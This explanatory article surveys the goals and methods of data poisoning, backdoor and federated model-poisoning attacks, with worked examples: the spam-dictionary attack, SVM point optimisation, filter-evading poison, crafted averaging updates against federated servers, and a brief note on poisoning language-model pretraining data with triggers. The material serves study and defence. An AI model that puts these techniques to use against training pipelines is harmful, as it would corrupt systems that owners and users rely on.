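# The goals of poisoning and backdoor attacks on machine learning models

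## What can someone who tampers with training be trying to achieve?

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A training-time attack is deliberate interference with how a model learns, as opposed to fooling a finished model with a misleading input. Data poisoning, the most studied kind, means adding, changing or removing training examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers corrupted a system that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. In 2008, other researchers attacked a spam filter by sending spam full of words from legitimate emails, which made the filter start rejecting legitimate emails too.

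Attackers of the same system can have different goals. A spammer may want to make a filter so unreliable that people switch it off. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes a company with a narrower aim. It floods a customer with spam that mentions a competitor's name, so that the filter sends the competitor's real offers to the junk folder but otherwise works normally.

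### Training, and a model that decides on loans

Suppose a bank uses its file of past loans to train a model that approves or refuses loan applications. Each past loan is a training example with features, such as the applicant's income, existing debt, years in their current job and the purpose they wrote on the form, and a label that records whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. The model is a formula with adjustable parameters, written together as θ, that turns the features into a probability of repayment. The bank approves an application when that probability is high enough. A loss function L measures how far the model's predictions are from the recorded labels, and training searches for parameters that make L small on the file.

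Neural networks usually train by stochastic gradient descent. At each step the training program draws a small batch B of examples and computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the loss fastest. It then moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla_{\theta} L(B; \theta_{\text{old}})$$

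The learning rate η sets the length of the step. The program repeats this update a fixed number of times, or until training converges, meaning the parameters settle and the loss stops falling. Every example in a batch contributes to the gradient, whether it is a genuine loan record or a forged one, so anyone who can add records to the file can change the parameters.

How much an attacker can do depends on who runs the training. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse et al., 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, distinguishes three arrangements. A bank, for example, may train a model from scratch on data from outside sources. It may download a model that someone else trained and fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller dataset of its own). Or it may send its data to an outside company and get a finished model back. An attacker inside that company controls the whole training procedure,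 though the bank can still check the model's accuracy on loan records it didn't send.

With federated learning, ten banks that may not show each other their customers' records can still train one model together. Each bank computes an update to the model's parameters on its own records and sends only that update to a server, which combines the ten updates, often by averaging them. A dishonest bank doesn't need to forge records, because it can send any update it likes. Changing updates or parameters directly is called model poisoning.

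For the loan model, the possible goals come out as follows.

- In an indiscriminate attack (also called an availability or untargeted attack), the attacker wants the model to misjudge applicants in general, so that the bank loses money or gives the model up.
- An attacker who disrupts convergence wants the parameters never to settle, so that the bank has no usable model at all.
- In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the wrong decision for particular applicants chosen in advance, say approval for an accomplice with heavy debts whose form nobody has doctored.
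- In a backdoor attack, the attacker wants a model that decides normally until a trigger appears, for instance an odd phrase in the purpose field that always brings approval.
- An attacker with a target model in mind wants training to end at specific parameters, and so at one exact scoring formula.
- An attacker on fairness wants a model that is as accurate as before but refuses one group of applicants far more often than another.

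### One formula for most of the goals

Most of these goals fit a single description in two levels. The attacker picks a set of poisoned examples P from the permitted choices 𝓑, the budget. The bank then trains on its clean data D together with P. A number A, the attacker's loss, is low when the resulting model does what the attacker wants:

$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{B}} \; A\big(\theta^{*}(P)\big) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \theta^{*}(P) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; L(D \cup P; \theta)$$

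The overview *Wild Patterns* (2017) describes the same division in words. The outer problem is the attacker's objective, which the attacker usually measures on untainted data, and the inner problem is ordinary learning on the poisoned data. In federated learning, the attacker chooses an update instead of P, and the inner problem includes how the server combines that update with the honest ones.

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) defines the attacker's budget in two ways. A bounded attacker may alter up to n examples, changing each one's features by a distance of at most ε and its label by at most ν. An unbounded attacker may add or remove up to n examples of any kind. Experimenters more often state the budget as a poisoning ratio, the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones, although some divide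 by the total.

A toy model with one parameter shows both levels. Suppose the bank approves everyone whose income exceeds a threshold, and training puts the threshold in the middle of whichever gap between incomes misclassifies the fewest past loans. Three past borrowers earned 10, 20 and 30 thousand and defaulted; three earned 40, 50 and 60 thousand and repaid. Training puts the threshold at 35, which classifies all six correctly. An attacker who wants errors in general adds three forged defaults at an income of 55. A threshold of 35 would misclassify all three forgeries, while a threshold of 57.5 misclassifies only the genuine borrowers at 40 and 50, so training moves it to 57.5 and two of the six genuine borrowers get the wrong answer. Another attacker only wants the bank to refuse one applicant, who earns 38. A single forged default at 39 moves the threshold to 39.5, so the model refuses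 that applicant and still classifies all six genuine borrowers correctly. Training followed the same rule both times, but the attackers needed different poison because they had different loss functions.

The table gives the attacker's loss for each goal that fits. V is a set of ordinary applications with correct labels, T is the set of chosen applications with the labels the attacker wants, and V′ is a set of ordinary applications with the trigger added and the labels the attacker wants. The function g measures the gap between two groups, for instance in how often the model approves them.

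| Goal | Attacker's loss A(θ) |
|---|---|
| Errors in general | $-L(V; \theta)$ |
| Failure on chosen inputs | $L(V; \theta) + L(T; \theta)$ |
| Hidden trigger | $L(V; \theta) + L(V'; \theta)$ |
| A chosen target model | $\lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{target}} \rVert^{2}$ |
| Accurate but unfair | $L(V; \theta) - g(\theta)$ |

The losses for general errors, chosen inputs and triggers are those of Cinà and colleagues, rearranged; the other two extend the pattern. The minus sign in the top row sets the two levels against each other, since training lowers the loss on data of the same kind on which the attacker raises it. Where L(V; θ) appears with a plus sign, the attacker has a stake in the model's accuracy, because an accurate model attracts no suspicion. (The survey also merges its three cases into one expression, but the signs it prints for the coefficient β are reversed. An attacker who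 wants one specific wrong answer must lower the loss on that answer, which takes β = 1 where the survey has −1.)

Using the formula to find the best P takes a lot of computation. Testing one candidate for P means training a model, and the standard gradient method for improving P requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. Cinà and colleagues note that the time for this grows with the cube of the number of parameters and the memory with the square, so a network of a million parameters would need a matrix of a trillion entries. Many published attacks therefore use shortcuts, such as flipping labels or pasting a ready-made trigger onto examples, which produce less than optimal poison.

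Writing the attacks in a common form also helps defenders. Sosnin and colleagues compute an interval that contains every set of parameters an attacker with a given budget could produce, then look for the worst value of the attacker's objective inside it. The same interval gives guarantees against indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks, since only the objective changes. The guarantees may be loose, because the interval also includes parameters that no poison would produce.

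Disrupting convergence does not fit the two-level problem, because the attacker's loss scores a finished model and training that never settles does not produce one. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017), which introduced a less computationally demanding way of solving the two-level problem, treats it as common to all poisoning attacks, and this is right for attacks that end in a model. Sosnin and colleagues treat training as a procedure that runs for a fixed number of steps and returns whatever parameters it then holds, so there is always something to score. But scoring those parameters by their errors turns the goal back into an indiscriminate attack, which is a different goal because training can converge on a useless model or move forever among tolerable ones. An attacker who wants to disrupt convergence cares about the whole sequence of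 parameters, for example that the steps between them never shrink, and an A that depends only on the final parameters cannot express that.

### Inputs to harm and inputs to leave alone

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker's goals using two sets of inputs, without any loss function. The attacker wants the model to fail on the first set and work as before on the second. Failure on the first set is called target damage, and lost accuracy on the second is called collateral damage.

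An indiscriminate attacker wants to corrupt the loan model's decisions on all applications. A targeted attacker wants to corrupt only the decision on an accomplice's application and leave the rest intact. A backdoor attacker wants to leave decisions on every ordinary application intact, but corrupt them when someone adds the trigger phrase to those applications. Jagielski and colleagues introduce a case between the targeted and indiscriminate attacks, in which the attacker wants to corrupt decisions for a subpopulation, such as self-employed applicants under thirty. This subpopulation includes people who have not applied yet and whom the attacker has never heard of.

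The two sets help predict how a victim will discover the attack. In an availability attack, the attacker has no decisions to keep intact, so the damage shows in the bank's ordinary statistics. Vassilev and colleagues observe that monitoring standard performance measures usually reveals such attacks. An attack that causes one wrong decision among thousands hardly changes those statistics. A backdoor changes them even less, because a test set of ordinary applications contains only cases where the attacker has taken care to preserve the model's behavior.

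The scheme does not fit every goal. An attacker who targets fairness can move errors from one group to another without changing total accuracy, and no single application needs to belong to either set. An attacker who wants to produce a particular target model has a goal about its parameters, regardless of what it does with any given input.

### What the attacker may control

Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities: control of the training data, the model, the test data and the source code, a limit on control of the labels, and query access (the ability to send inputs to the model and see its answers). Dividing these capabilities somewhat more finely separates attackers in quite different positions.

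An attacker who controls examples can add, alter or remove training records, but may well not control labels, the outcomes attached to those records. For instance, a broker who submits loan applications for clients can falsify details on the forms but cannot decide whether the clients repay. Poisoning without control of labels is called a clean-label attack, and every poisoned example in it looks correctly labelled. Vassilev and colleagues consider this restriction realistic and cite malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a shared platform and antivirus software then assigns the label.

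Control of updates arises in distributed training. If one of ten banks training a model together is dishonest, it can send any update it likes, but the server still mixes that update with the other nine. An attacker who controls the parameters or code, such as an outside trainer or the supplier of a software library, avoids this dilution by editing the finished parameters or the program that produces them. Vassilev and colleagues count control of updates and control of parameters together as model control, which hides this difference.

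Besides data and parameters, training depends on the order of the batches, the random values the parameters start from, and, in many networks, dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each step. An attacker who controls data order and randomness can attack the model without falsifying any loan records. Vassilev and colleagues count the random number generator as part of the source code, and cite an attack in which a supplier manipulates dropout so that the model does worse on certain classes.

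Using a backdoor requires control of test inputs, which is the ability to change what the finished model receives. Someone has to get the trigger phrase onto the form, whereas an accomplice in a targeted attack submits an unaltered one. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

Attackers need knowledge of the model to make good use of whatever control they have. White-box attackers know the training data and the model's design and settings, black-box attackers know almost nothing about them, and grey-box attackers have partial knowledge. Grey-box attackers often collect similar data, train a stand-in model and craft their poison against that, hoping it will also work on the real one. Knowledge of the test inputs also matters, and researchers often assume attackers have it without saying so.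 Cinà and colleagues criticise experiments that craft poison for a particular test image and then measure success on that same image. Such poison may fail if the input changes slightly, for example if the camera angle is different or, for the loan model, if an accomplice's income has risen by the time of the application.

Finally, repeated access is the ability to act more than once, either in many rounds of training or by querying the model and adjusting the poison based on its answers. In federated learning, this can affect whether the damage lasts. Vassilev and colleagues report that most backdoors in federated learning disappear if the compromised participants no longer take part regularly.

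### How researchers classify the attacks

Cinà and colleagues start from the framework in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* and describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. They divide the goal into three parts. The first is the security property that the attack violates, which can be integrity (the system works normally apart from some wrong decisions), availability (it becomes useless to legitimate users) or privacy (it leaks information). The second is whether the attack concerns specific inputs or any input, and the third is whether the attacker wants one specific wrong answer or any wrong answer. They classify attacks as indiscriminate, targeted or backdoor poisoning. They consider only centralised training, in which one party holds all the data, so they have no class for false updates.

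In the NIST taxonomy of March 2025, which draws on this framework, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's objective as availability poisoning, targeted poisoning, backdoor poisoning or model poisoning. The first three are named for their effects, but model poisoning is named for its method, the direct modification of a model. They explain that this method can lower accuracy overall, cause errors on a few chosen inputs or plant a backdoor. If a bank slips a trigger phrase into a shared model through its updates, the attack is therefore both model poisoning and backdoor poisoning. A report that mentions only "model poisoning" doesn't specify how the attack affected the model's decisions.

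Research on federated learning commonly uses two classes. Untargeted attacks lower the accuracy of the shared model or keep it from converging, and targeted attacks, which include backdoors, produce errors of the attacker's choosing. The word "targeted" therefore has a wide sense that includes backdoors and a narrow sense that covers only attacks in which the attacker leaves the chosen inputs unaltered. Both senses can appear on the same page. Jagielski and colleagues, for example, list an attack as "Federated Targeted" in a comparison table and call it a federated backdoor in the caption. The word "objective" is also ambiguous. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, sort attack goals into untargeted, targeted and backdoor, and reserve "attack objective" for what the attacker alters, which may be labels, inputs or both.

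| Goal | Vassilev and colleagues | Cinà and colleagues | Federated learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in general | availability | indiscriminate | untargeted |
| Training that never settles | no class; availability is nearest | no class | untargeted |
| Failure on chosen inputs | targeted | targeted | targeted |
| Hidden trigger | backdoor | backdoor | targeted |
| A chosen target model | model poisoning, by its means | no class | depends on the model chosen |
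| Accurate but unfair | no class | indiscriminate | no settled place |

Unfairness, in the bottom row, is hard to classify. It has no class of its own among NIST's four, and Cinà and colleagues put attacks on fairness under indiscriminate poisoning. Their shorter article does the same, and adds attacks that make a model slower or use more energy. Yet they define indiscriminate poisoning by the model's loss of accuracy, and also say that these particular attacks preserve accuracy. The difference matters to a bank that outsources its training. The bank would test the returned model on held-back loans and send it back if it made many mistakes, which is why Cinà and colleagues think that ordinary indiscriminate attacks do not suit outsourced training. But a model that was accurate overall would pass the same test even if it refused one group of applicants far more often than another.

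## How much poisoned data does it take to make a model wrong across the board?

The share of poisoned data an attacker needs depends on how much a single record can change the model. One forged record among a hundred can ruin a simple model, but adding 3% poisoned data to a modern image classifier's training set may lower its accuracy by only a few points.

### Worms and spam

*Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) describes an attack on Polygraph, a program that writes signatures for recognising computer worms. It collects suspicious network messages, looks for strings of bytes that many of them share, and combines those strings into a signature that a firewall can use to block matching messages. Some harmless messages, or noise, always end up in the collection, so Polygraph's designers made it tolerate them. They reported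 that it still worked when noise made up 80% of the collection.

In this attack, a worm sends a decoy with every copy of itself. Each decoy shares long random strings with its copy but lacks the few bytes the worm needs to break into a machine. Polygraph groups messages by repeatedly merging the two groups whose shared strings are rarest in innocent traffic. Two copies of the worm share only the few essential bytes, while a copy and its decoy share the long random strings, which are rarer. Polygraph therefore pairs each copy with its decoy and writes a signature from strings that the next copy will not contain. One decoy per copy makes 50% noise, which Perdisci and colleagues found can be enough to keep Polygraph from reliably producing useful signatures.

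Few attackers can supply half of the training data. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, needed far less for their attack on SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes scores each word w by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate email:

$$P_S(w) = \frac{p(w)}{p(w) + q(w)}$$

Here p(w) is the share of spam emails in the training set that contain the word w, and q(w) is the same share for legitimate emails. A score near 1 indicates spam. The attacker sends emails containing an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. The victim correctly labels them as spam, so the attacker doesn't need to control the labels.

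Suppose the training set holds 5,000 emails of each kind. A word that occurs in 50 legitimate emails and no spam has a score of 0. Adding 101 dictionary emails raises its score to 0.66, and raises the score of a word found in only five legitimate emails to 0.95. SpamBayes smooths these scores and combines those of a message's most informative words, so a legitimate email with a few unusual words begins to look like spam. With 101 attack emails, 1% of the training set, SpamBayes classed so many legitimate emails as spam or "unsure" that Nelson and colleagues thought most users would gain nothing by keeping it.

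The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because it counts emails rather than words. Nelson and colleagues also tried a list of 90,000 words taken from internet newsgroups. The 204 emails containing this list made up 2% of the messages but had 6.4 times as many words as all the genuine email, so about 86% of the words in the training data were poison.

### Flipped labels and the attack on support vector machines

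SpamBayes scores each word independently, so an attacker can add as many words as possible. Attackers have to choose more carefully against most models. The crudest method is label flipping, in which the attacker changes the labels of some records but not their features, for instance by marking repaid loans as defaults. This requires control of the labels but no knowledge of the model. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes it as the usual way to study indiscriminate damage. Attackers who know more can flip the labels that will do the most harm. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes how Xiao and Eckert turned this choice into an optimisation problem for support vector machines.

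A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible on both sides. It pays a penalty, the hinge loss, for each training point that lies inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, started from one flipped label and then moved the mislabelled point to where it did more harm. If x_c is the position of the poison point and f is the SVM trained with the point there, the attacker wants the largest hinge loss on a separate validation set of points x_k with labels y_k:

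$$\max_{x_c} \; \sum_k \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_k f_{x_c}(x_k)\big)$$

The attack runs as follows.

1. The attacker copies a training point, gives the copy the label of the other class, and adds it to the training data.
2. The attacker trains the SVM on the data with this point included.
3. The attacker calculates how the validation loss would change if the poison point moved slightly in each direction.
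4. The attacker moves the point a short, fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 until the loss hardly rises any more.

Step 3 is the difficult one because the poison point affects the loss only through the boundary that training produces. Biggio and colleagues used a property of SVMs to get around this. Training points fall into three groups: those outside the margin, those on its edge, and those that violate it. As long as no point changes groups, the boundary shifts smoothly as the poison point moves, and a formula gives the size of the shift without retraining. Each move of the poison point has to be small because the formula fails once a point changes groups.

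Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, such as 7 and 1, training each SVM on 100 images. In the runs they show, a single poison image raised the error from between 2 and 5% to between 15 and 20%, well above the error from flipping its label alone. As the attack altered an image of a 7 labelled as a 1, the 7 straightened and came to look more like a 1. The attacker knew all 100 training images, which they call generally unrealistic, though they suggest an attacker could use similar data instead. Results also varied a good deal between runs because the training sets were so small.

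### Why one point can outweigh a hundred

Biggio and colleagues had to limit how far the poison point could move, because with a linear SVM, whose boundary is a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent, the validation loss could rise indefinitely as the point moved away from the data. Linear regression has the same weakness, and the arithmetic is short enough to do by hand.

Take a model that predicts y as θ times x, a line through the origin with slope θ. Least-squares training chooses the slope that makes the sum of the squared errors smallest:

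$$\theta = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

A hundred clean points at x = 1, y = 1 give a slope of 100/100 = 1. An attacker adds one point at x = 10, y = −20. The top of the fraction becomes 100 − 200 and the bottom 100 + 100, so the slope falls to −0.5 and the model predicts a negative y for every clean point. The attacker can get any other slope s by placing the point at x = 10, y = 20s − 10. Collecting more clean data would not help, because the attacker can place the point further out. With a million clean points, one poisoned point at x = 1,000, y = −2,000 again gives a slope of −0.5.

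Now suppose the training program rejects any record in which x or y lies outside the range from −1 to 1. The most harmful point the attacker can still add is x = 1, y = −1, which lowers the slope only to 99/101, or about 0.98. To reach −0.5, the attacker now needs at least 300 forged points, three times the number of clean ones. This is an example of the threshold that limits which models poison can produce. The program has to limit both x and y, because if it checked only x, a single point at x = 1, y = −150 would lower the slope to about −0.5.

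A point's influence on the slope is proportional to its x-value multiplied by its error, so one record can have as much influence as the attacker likes unless those values are limited. If they are, the attacker needs more records. Much real data has such limits. Pixels have a minimum and a maximum brightness, and a bank can reject an application that states an income of ten billion. SpamBayes did not limit the length of an email, so each dictionary email could change the scores of nearly a hundred thousand words.

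### Attacks on neural networks

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) tests how well indiscriminate attacks work on larger models and full-sized datasets. The attacker knows the training data, the victim's architecture and the training procedure, but not the test images, and can add poisoned data equal to 3% of the clean training set. The attack is clean-label, meaning it leaves the labels unchanged.

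A second neural network, the generator, produces the poison by altering genuine training images. It first learns to reproduce the images faithfully, so that the poison starts out looking like real data. The attacker then simulates a victim and alternates between training it for 20 steps and training the generator for one. Each generator step accounts for how the victim's parameters would respond to a change in the poison. Computing that response exactly would require inverting the enormous matrix that makes the two-level problem so computationally demanding, so Lu and colleagues approximate it with an iterative method whose computation per step grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. Finally, the attacker fixes the poison, instead of recomputing it at every training step as some stronger attackers can. A new victim then trains from scratch on the clean and poisoned images together.

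The experiments used 42,000 clean training images from MNIST and 35,000 from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The table compares the attack with label flipping at the same 3% poisoning rate.

| Data | Victim | Clean accuracy (%) | Points lost to label flipping | Points lost to the attack of Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 92.35 | 1.52 | 2.79 |
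| MNIST | Three-layer network | 98.04 | 0.05 | 1.50 |
| MNIST | Small convolutional network | 99.13 | 0.01 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional network | 69.44 | 0.45 | 4.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, a deeper network | 94.95 | 0.16 | 5.54 |

Label flipping barely affects the neural networks. The flipping rule given for MNIST, ten minus the digit, leaves every 5 with its correct label, but that can hardly explain so small an effect. The losses in the last column are also modest, given how much the attacker knows. They look larger as error rates. The convolutional network's error rate on MNIST rises from 0.87% to 1.98%, and ResNet-18's rises from 5.05% to 10.59%. Poisoning 3% of the data can therefore double a good model's errors and still leave it right about nine times out of ten.

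The effect of poisoning depends on the size of the training set as well as the share of poison. Lu and colleagues found that two older attacks, including the one on SVMs, weakened as the training set grew, even though the poison stayed at 3%. The back-gradient attack of 2017 had worked on 1,000 MNIST images, but on the full set it took 2,153 hours of computation and lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.09 points. So an error rate of 15 to 20% from one poison image among 100 doesn't reliably predict the effect of 600 such images among 60,000.

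*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports much greater damage. Corrupting 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training samples (2.5%) lowered accuracy by about 14 points, while the best earlier attack in the comparison lowered it by less than one point. The attack uses metagradients to choose the corruptions. A metagradient is the gradient of the finished model's loss with respect to choices made before training, here the contents of the corrupted samples, and computing it requires working back through the entire training run. Metagradients are often of little use in a standard training setup, because the final loss changes erratically as the data change. The researchers therefore measure how smoothly a training procedure responds to small changes in its data, and pick settings that make the response smoother, such as a wider network and a scaled-down final output. These settings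 reduce accuracy only slightly.

The attacker in this experiment does not know the test data, but knows exactly how the victim will train and can replace existing records, whereas the attacker in Lu and colleagues' experiment can only add new ones. The method also begins by adjusting the victim's training so that metagradients work well on it, and a victim who trains in another way may lose less accuracy. The paper calls its attack "the first effective accuracy-degrading data poisoning attack", which is hard to reconcile with the 5.54 points that ResNet-18 lost in 2022, although the two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison.

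### Language models

Developers train large language models on text from millions of websites, and outsiders can add text to many of them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) concludes that third parties can poison this training data at a practical scale. It also warns that languages with little text online may be easier to saturate. How much an attacker could lower a model's general ability this way is a separate question.

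Random noise of the kind that gets into training data by accident did little harm in one experiment. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained language models the size of GPT-2 (2019) on web text mixed with random sequences of tokens, the word fragments that such models process. The loss on clean text rose by 0.2% when noise made up 5% of the mixture, and by about 1% when it made up 20%. On four text-classification tasks, simple classifiers built on the model with 20% noise averaged 71.26% accuracy, against 71.16% without noise. Ru and colleagues explain that gibberish and real text do not overlap, so a model can learn a little about the noise while hardly changing its predictions for real sentences.

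A deliberate attacker would write text that looks real but is wrong. The Poison Fountain project, which Landymore (2026) describes in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, does this with computer code. It gives website owners links to a nearly endless supply of code with logic errors, and they can hide these links in their pages for the programs that collect training data to find. Its organisers say they want to damage AI systems in general, so the goal is indiscriminate. Landymore reports no measured effect on any model and notes that AI companies may be able to filter the material out. The "denial-of-service" attack in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) is a backdoor rather than an indiscriminate attack, because a trigger sets it off.

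### Unlearnable examples

Some people poison data that belongs to them. A photographer who puts pictures online may want nobody to be able to train a useful model on them, and can add a faint disturbance to every picture before publishing it. Researchers call such pictures unlearnable examples. In the formula for poisoning, the victim normally trains on clean data D together with poison P. Here D is missing:

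$$\theta^{*}(P) \in \arg\min_{\theta} L(P; \theta), \qquad P = \{(x_i + \sigma_i,\; y_i)\}, \qquad \lVert \sigma_i \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

Each picture x_i keeps its correct label y_i and receives a small disturbance σ_i, limited in size by ε. The disturbance can be different for each picture or the same for a whole class. If every picture of a cat carries the same faint pattern, a network can lower its training loss by learning the pattern, without learning much about cats. A network that does this fails on new pictures because they lack the pattern.

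The poisoning ratio is undefined here because there are no clean examples to divide by, so Lu and colleagues treat these attacks separately from their own. An outsider who can only add records to a clean dataset cannot alter all of it, so results on unlearnable examples do not show what 3% of poison can do. The protection is also weaker than the photographer may think. Anyone who finds enough clean pictures of cats elsewhere can train on those too, and people who want to train on the protected pictures can wait for better methods, since the published pictures will not change. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026) cites, among other work, a method for making the disturbances withstand data augmentation (the random changes that training programs often make to pictures) and another for learning from protected data regardless. Lu and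 colleagues mention a criticism by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues that such protection gives "a false sense of security".

### Filtering the training data

Data sanitisation means removing suspicious records before training. It would stop the regression attack above, since a point at x = 10, y = −20 stands far apart from a hundred points at x = 1, y = 1. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters. Each gives every record a score for how unusual it is and discards the highest-scoring share of each class, for example 5%. The filters look for records that

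- lie far from the average of their class,
- lie far from that average along the line that joins the averages of the two classes,
- have a high loss under a model trained on all the data, poison included,
- do not fit the few main patterns of variation in the data, or
- lie far from their five nearest neighbours.

None of the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past these filters, so they designed three that did. Against the nearest-neighbour filter, the attacker puts many poison points in the same place. A forged loan with strange features would normally have no close neighbours, but it does if the attacker adds several identical copies. This repetition need not weaken the attack, as Koh and colleagues prove that an attack on a two-class SVM can be just as effective with only two distinct poison points, each repeated many times. Filters that use class averages are harder to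 fool, because a few extra points hardly change an average. For those, the attacker searches only among points that the filter would accept.

To get past the loss-based filter, the attacker first looks for decoy parameters, which fit the clean training data fairly well but do badly on test data. The attacker then looks for poison points that have a low loss at those parameters and will make training end there. The poisoned model fits these points well, so the defender cannot find them by looking for records that fit badly. Regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small and so limits the effect of any one record, can make the attack more damaging, because the model can then fit the few poison points only by giving up accuracy elsewhere.

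Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error of a linear SVM from 3% to 24% on emails from the company Enron and from 12% to 29% on film reviews, with the filters in place. The attacker knew the clean training data, the victim's training procedure and the test set, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast. The filters were automatic, and Koh and colleagues accept that a human reader might still find the poisoned examples odd.

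Nelson and colleagues proposed Reject On Negative Impact, a defense that judges each email by its effect on training rather than its appearance and leaves out those that make the spam filter much worse. It greatly reduced the effect of the dictionary attack, in which a single email does a lot of damage. It should work less well when many records each do a little damage, like the forged points that each lower the slope by 0.02.

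### Noticing the damage

An owner who cannot find the poison can still see from ordinary test results that the model has become worse. Poison in the test data hides little of the damage. If 3% of the test set were also poisoned, and the model classified every poisoned email as the attacker wished, a 24% error rate on genuine emails would appear as about 23%.

To notice the damage, the owner needs something to compare the result with. A bank that retrains its loan model every month will see at once if the error jumps from 3% to 24%, and can go back to last month's model while it looks for the cause. A bank training its first model has no earlier figure, and may take an error of 29% to mean that defaults are hard to predict. Losses of a point or two, like those on MNIST, are easy to blame on an ordinary change in the data. Some attackers don't mind if the damage is discovered. In the scenario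 of Nelson and colleagues, the spammer needs people to notice that their filter is failing so that they switch it off.

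## Can a single participant stop training from converging?

If a server averages the updates it receives, one dishonest participant can stop training from converging. Other ways of combining updates limit what one participant can do, but an attacker can still interfere with training by sending updates close to the honest ones. Someone who can only supply training data, or only choose its order, has less power but can still ruin training under some conditions.

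### Diverging, stalling and settling on a useless model

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and its loss is θ²/2, which is smallest at θ = 0. The gradient is then θ, so with a learning rate of 0.1 each honest step brings θ 10% closer to 0. An attacker who can replace the gradient can make training fail in three ways.

- Sending −θ makes θ grow by 10% at every step. The parameter diverges, and the loss rises without limit.
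- Sending 0 leaves θ where it is, so training stalls.
- Sending θ − 5 makes θ settle at 5, where the loss is 12.5. Training converges, but on a useless model.

An owner who watches the loss will soon notice divergence, but can more easily mistake a stall for a badly chosen learning rate. When the model settles in the wrong place, the loss flattens out as it does in healthy training, but at too high a value. Researchers often group these three outcomes together. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) uses "convergence prevention" for any attack that keeps the server from reaching good accuracy, and it measures accuracy rather than the movement of the parameters.

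### How one participant controls the average

A Byzantine participant is one that may send the server any update at all. The term comes from the Byzantine generals problem, a 1982 puzzle about reaching agreement when some parties may lie, and it covers broken machines as well as malicious ones.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a server cannot withstand even one Byzantine participant if it adds up the updates with fixed weights. Let V₁ to Vₙ be the updates, here gradients, and let λ₁ to λₙ be weights other than zero. The server computes

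$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i V_i$$

Suppose participant n wants the result to be some vector U. Setting F equal to U and solving for Vₙ gives

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i\Big)$$

Participant n is free to send this vector, and the server then computes exactly U. In a plain average every weight is 1/n, so the vector is nU minus the sum of the other updates.

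Suppose ten participants train a model together and the nine honest ones each send an update of 2, for a sum of 18. An attacker who wants an average of −1 sends 10 × (−1) − 18 = −28. The server then computes (18 − 28)/10 = −1 and moves the parameter the wrong way, so the loss rises. Sending −18 instead would make the average 0 and stall the training. More honest participants would not help, because the attacker can send a larger negative number. Against 999 honest updates of 2, the attacker would send −2,998 to get the same average of −1.

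Blanchard and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the other updates, which it must to hit U exactly, but a good guess does nearly as well. If the nine honest updates average 2.1, an update of −28 still brings the overall average to −0.91. A participant can use the same arithmetic to install a model of its choosing, by scaling up its update so that averaging doesn't dilute it.

An update of −28 among nine 2s is easy to spot. The server could defend against it by using only the update with the smallest total squared distance to the others. This works against one attacker but fails against two who cooperate. Suppose eight honest participants send 2, one attacker sends −106 and the other sends −10, which is the average of all ten updates. The average of a set of numbers always has the smallest total squared distance to them. Here the total is 10,368 for −10 and 11,808 for each honest update,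 so the server uses −10.

### Krum and Multi-Krum

Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule called Krum, which leaves distant updates out of the calculation. The server assumes that at most f of the n participants are Byzantine.

1. For each update, it finds the n − f − 2 other updates nearest to it.
2. It adds up the squared distances to those neighbours, which gives the update's score.
3. It uses the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

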